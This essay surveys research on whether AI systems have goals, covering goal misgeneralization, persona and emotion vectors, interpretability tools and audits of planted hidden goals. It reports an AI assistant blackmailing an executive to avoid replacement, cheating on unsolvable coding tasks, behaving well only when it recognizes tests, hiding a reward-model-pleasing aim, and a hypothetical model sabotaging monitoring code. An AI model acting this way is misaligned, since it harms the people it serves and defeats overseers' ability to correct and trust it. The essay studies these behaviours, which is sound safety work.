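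Another objection is that attributing a goal to a system can predict behavior it has never shown. Suppose a chess program has never promoted a pawn to a knight, because a queen is nearly always better. Its past habits give no reason to expect it ever will, but "It is trying to win" predicts that it will do so in the rare position where a knight wins. This is a strong reason to keep talking about goals, and a reductionist has to explain why so many separate heuristics would together produce behavior that looks goal-directed. However, predictions based on goals can fail. Leela's network often found a winning sacrifice and then played a safe move, which a list of its habits would have predicted better.

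### The coin as a test

The coin-collecting agent of Langosco and colleagues lets us test some of these claims. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, training an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then testing it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping.

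Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline implied, so it may have been weakly drawn to the coin.

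The result is evidence against the idea that training picks goals at random, and against the assumption that it instils the goal its designers had in mind. The agent learned to move right because that goal fitted the training levels and was apparently easier to learn. When 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, training did not produce a strange policy either, although one reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that an astronomical number of strange policies would have fitted those levels too. But the experiment provides little evidence about scheming, because the agent could not have understood that it was in training.

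Whether an agent has a goal depends partly on what the goal is compared with. Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour by comparing the hypothesis that the agent pursues some reward with the hypothesis that it is a "device" following some fixed policy. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right ten times and goes right every time. If all 1,024 policies are equally likely, the probability of this under the device hypothesis is about 0.001. If there are four equally likely goals, one of which is to go right, and an agent follows its goal 90% of the time, the probability under the goal hypothesis is about 0.087, nearly 90 times as high. But if "always go right" has a prior probability of one half among the possible policies, the probability under the device hypothesis rises to about 0.5, well above that of the goal hypothesis. The definition needs a prior, and choosing one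 raises the same problem as the counting argument.

The agent's "actor," which chooses moves, and its "critic," which estimates future reward, also appear to have learned different things. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a location. This counts against the view that one underlying goal drives everything the agent does. The agent can still have a stable tendency to go right, which is enough to predict that it will miss many coins.

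### What the argument for risk needs

Some claims about dangerous AI systems depend on much less than others.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A system will competently do the wrong thing in a new situation | A stable disposition, such as moving right |
| A system will gather resources or resist shutdown because this helps with almost any goal | A disposition flexible enough to produce new plans from new information |
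| A system will behave well in training so that it can act differently later | An aim that outlasts the current task and guides its reasoning about training |
| A system will probably scheme because most possible goals lead to scheming | Goals that are fixed separately from behaviour, and a reason to count them equally |

Only the claim based on counting needs goal realism as Belrose and Pope define it. A reductionist can accept the others if the learned behaviours fit together in the right way. Scheming and resistance to shutdown both involve plans that the system may never have made before, so they require a disposition that responds to new facts much as a person's goal does, rather than just a list of past habits.

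### Goals that belong to a character

A language model can write the lines of both a murderer and a detective, so anyone who attributes a goal to it must ask whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character or, more precisely, as keeping many characters possible and narrowing them down as the conversation continues.

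Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a game of twenty questions, in which the model plays a character who says it has thought of an object, answers the questions, and finally names one. If the user regenerates the last answer, the character may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. No object had been chosen beforehand, even though the character said one had. On this view, a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off is playing a character who wants to survive. Shanahan and colleagues do not find this entirely reassuring, because a character with access to email or a bank account can do real harm.

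Later experiments found internal states that seem to control which character the model plays. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave people. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect with a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning the feature up made an ordinary model give malicious answers, and turning it down made the retrained model give fewer.

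The chess argument also applies to a character. We can predict the model's answers about enslaving people by supposing that it now plays a villain, but not from a list of the habits in the training data, which would mention only insecure code.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up by comparing a model's activations when it displayed a trait with those when it did not. Adding a direction to the activations produced the trait, and movement along that direction during further training predicted how strongly the retrained model would show it.

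### Desperation and blackmail

The most detailed evidence concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without naming it. To get one direction, or "vector", per emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations on each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions that also varied in neutral text.

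The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user said they had taken 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller instead of 1,000 and felt great, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers.

The emotion vectors also affect what the model chooses. The researchers asked it to choose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and scored each activity with the Elo system used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose activity better predicted the model's preferences also tended to change those preferences more when added (*r* = 0.85).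 The results of reading the vectors and intervening on them therefore agree, as concordance requires.

In another test, the model played an email assistant called Alex, which learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version recognized such tests so often that it blackmailed no one. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the usual size of the activations raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting that vector, or adding the "calm" one, reduced the rate to zero.

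On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time when it was strongly increased. When it cheated, its text often showed no sign of desperation. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot of anger made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

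Large edits can push a network into states it would never reach by itself, but unedited runs also provide evidence. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model had begun to reply.

However, Sofroniew and colleagues did not find a lasting emotional state belonging to the Assistant, the character that Anthropic trains Claude to play. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and they work the same way for the user, the Assistant and people in stories. The researchers trained another probe to detect emotions that a character feels but does not show. It did well on dialogues like those it was trained on, but its strongest responses on ordinary documents had little to do with emotion. The model may look up the relevant emotion from earlier text whenever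 it needs it, rather than maintain a lasting state.

### Is the character still a fiction?

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. Sofroniew and colleagues nonetheless reject the idea that the emotions they study are "just" character simulation, because the model does its work by playing the Assistant. They call these states "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels anything.

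Some of what the Assistant says about itself is fiction. An earlier Claude model once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and no structure in the network could make that true. By contrast, experiments can refute the claim that the Assistant is more likely to cheat when the "desperate" vector is active, and the weights determine the result.

The Assistant also differs from a character in a novel because the language model's weights determine the probabilities of its answers to new questions. There is no fact about how Sherlock Holmes would answer a question that Arthur Conan Doyle never considered. If the Assistant's replies form a steady pattern, a realist in Dennett's sense can call the character's preferences real, even though the character began as an imitation of people in books.

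The evidence for any particular desire is weaker. Nobody has found a state in Claude that represents staying in operation as a goal. The "desperate" vector could make the Assistant try harder to get what it wants, or it could make the network treat the scene as one where people do desperate things. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by adding the vector only while the model reads another person's words. If this produced as much blackmail as adding it during the Assistant's own reasoning, the second explanation would be better.

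The early version of Claude also refrained from blackmail in 78% of unedited runs with the same weights, so "it wants to survive" is too simple a description of the network. It might still be true of Alex in a particular run, after the text has made Alex frightened and determined. As in the game of twenty questions, the network may not contain a single answer before the conversation begins, although its weights already fix the probability of each possible answer.

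## Can safety work do without an answer?

Companies release language models without knowing what goals the models have, or whether that question has an answer. The people who check the models have to do so without this knowledge. In December 2025 and December 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams announced that they had shifted from trying to explain whole networks to work that could make AI systems safer soon.

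### What the two teams gave up

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind changed its approach. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It now picks a practical problem and finds a measurable task to stand in for it, called a proxy task. The paper recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and steering, and inventing new ones only if these fail.

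Much of the team's evidence came from its own work on SAEs in 2024. The researchers got SAEs to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active entries. But they didn't know what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be before anyone could rely on the features.

They learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. They predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that SAEs are good for generating hypotheses nobody had thought of. Simple probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

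The failed prediction is some evidence against realism about SAE features. If the features were the quantities the network uses, a classifier based on them should have been more likely to work on new data. But SAEs leave out part of each activation, so the classifier may have lacked information even if its features were real.

Nanda's example of success is much simpler. Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the tests, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

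Nanda, Engels and colleagues cannot rule out that more ambitious research would eventually work, and they do not say it should stop. But Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so researchers who pursue only foreseeable benefits may miss the most important discoveries. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

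*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for practical tools has grown. Newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Researchers also need to find out why AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

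Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that turn activations into text, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also continues to study how models think and how training shapes their behaviour in new situations.

Both teams still want true explanations, though they have given up on complete ones, at least for now. Nanda wants "true and useful insights", and both teams want to know why a model did what it did. This is a more modest realism than the hope of listing every feature. But a team that judges its tools mainly by whether they help may end up relying on one without knowing what it measures.

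### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a network's internal state into words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations at one token and writes a short description. The reconstructor then predicts the activations from the description alone.

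Training rewards both parts for making the recovered activations resemble the originals. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activations. If the first error is 30% of the second, the score is 0.7. The evaluated NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training both parts on ordinary summaries of text. They then checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

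The NLA's descriptions have helped to find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, as if the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and when they looked, they found such examples.

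But the descriptions also contain many false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens.

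Nobody can check a claim about what the model is thinking the way they can check a claim about a text, by reading it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the verbalizer may make up the thoughts people want to monitor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answered this worry by testing whether the descriptions change when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing awareness of being tested if any of the descriptions indicated it. This measure found awareness in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, no response mentioned being tested. Steering the model towards awareness raised the measured rate, while more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged.

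This is a form of concordance, but only about the direction of a change. The measured rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, sampling 50 tokens would flag about 5% of responses and sampling 200 would flag about 18%. On a blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested.

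An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the NLA's description at the last token of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Adding this vector at that token made the model give odd numbers much more often than a random vector did. The edit did not ask for odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something the model used to choose.

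Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of the J-lens, which uses a fixed linear map to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A linear map is less able than a language model to produce a plausible but false explanation, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey still had to filter out spurious words.

### Goals that researchers planted

Researchers can test such tools on a model that was deliberately given a particular goal. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model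 to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim instead of 47 separate habits.

Four teams who did not know about the hidden aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the aim, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the fourth team. The experiment also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

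Later work suggests that the SAE's training data mattered a great deal. Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that did not include the invented documents. The model had the same goal both times. The SAE may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents. If so, it would be of little help in finding a goal that a model had pieced together from many documents, none of which stated it.

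Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an NLA, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. Agents that could only talk to the model and read the NLA's descriptions could find the hidden aim, although the NLA had not been trained on the invented documents. SAEs trained on the same generic text as the NLA did not reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The NLA's descriptions did connect the habits to this idea, though they did not help the agents find significantly more of the habits.

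It is less clear that the NLA was reading the aim from the activations. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the Oxford study, and it sometimes named the study even when the prompt was quite general. The mention may have come from this earlier learning. It would still be useful to an auditor, but it would not show that the activations at that token represented the aim. Researchers could test this by giving the same verbalizer activations from a model without the planted aim and checking whether it still mentioned the study.

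The researchers also knew which layer to examine. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through often contained references to particular biases, but none to reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model could try several layers, but would not know which result to trust if the results conflicted.

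In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining. They studied models with planted backdoors, which misbehave in response to a trigger, models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output, which is called subliminal learning. They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that detect the behaviour from the weights. The retraining had reused functions that the neurons already had, which also supports the case for neurons in the dispute over neurons and directions.

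The method needs a version of the model from before it acquired the behaviour. If a goal formed gradually during the main training, an auditor could compare earlier and later versions, but almost everything else about the model would have changed too.

### From planted goals to unplanned ones

Planted goals let researchers calibrate their tools, much as Hudson thinks Perrin used his most trusted method to check the others. Suppose a tool finds all 20 planted goals. A tool that missed 14% of such goals would do this only about 5% of the time, so the true miss rate is probably below 14%. But this reasoning applies only to goals that resemble the planted ones.

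A mercury thermometer that is accurate at a hundred temperatures between 0 and 100 °C will still fail at −40 °C, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. Someone who knows that the thermometer works by the expansion of a liquid can predict this failure, but not from its record alone. Similarly, researchers who know why an auditing tool works are better placed to predict where it will stop working.

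An unplanned goal could differ from the planted ones. The goal that Marks and colleagues planted was described in plain English documents and can be summed up in a short phrase. An unplanned goal might have no convenient name, which would make it hard for a tool that answers in English to describe. It might also be spread over many weights, as the goal of getting boxes onto targets was in the Sokoban network. And researchers who keep testing their tools on the same planted goal may end up with tools that are especially good at finding that one.

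More varied planted goals would help. Researchers could produce some through rewards alone, without documents that describe them, and keep others secret from the people who build the tools. Accidents can also serve as tests if researchers later find their causes. For example, nobody planned for Claude to answer in Russian, but the NLA's output suggested a cause that the researchers could confirm in the training data. That was a habit rather than a goal, but it is better evidence that the tool works outside staged cases than another planted goal would be.

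### Is usefulness enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Similarly, a company that catches more misbehaviour with a monitor than without it has a good reason to use the monitor, whether or not features are real. If several explanations of the network would support equally good monitors, the company doesn't need to know which is right, so identifiability hardly matters to it. It can also combine tools with different weaknesses and keep testing them as its models change.

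This is a good argument when people can see the mistakes. Doctors could see whether aspirin had brought down a fever. But a developer may never learn about misbehaviour that a monitor missed, and a model that recognizes tests can make both itself and the monitor look better than they are. The tests on Sonnet 4.5 seemed useful until the model learned to recognize them, and then their 0% result was misleading.

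Treating the corrected figure of 8% as an estimate of how the model would behave in real use also assumes that subtracting the vector changed whether the model treated the situation as a test. If the subtraction also made the model more careless, for instance, the estimate would be too high. A comparison with random vectors would not rule out a side effect specific to that vector.

Unlearning is the clearest example of what a company can miss by looking only at results. Shone and Dunlap studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. The training lowered the models' scores on a test of those facts, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and those that generalized seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. A developer who saw only the score would think the knowledge was gone, while one who knew the mechanism would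 expect that the right prompt or a little more training might bring it back.

An instrumentalist can reply that this shows only that developers should test their tools under more conditions, including interventions. That is good advice, but nobody can test every condition, and past success gives little reason to trust a tool in a new kind of case unless whatever made it succeed is still present. An auditing tool's reading therefore has to depend on something that also causes the behaviour. This requirement can be met without a complete account of the network or a unique list of its features.

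Some of the questions pragmatic researchers most want to answer are about causes. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be scheming or merely confused, and Nanda doesn't expect a proper response unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. A developer who accepted "confused" because it was the more convenient summary might rewrite the instructions and leave a scheming model in charge of the code.
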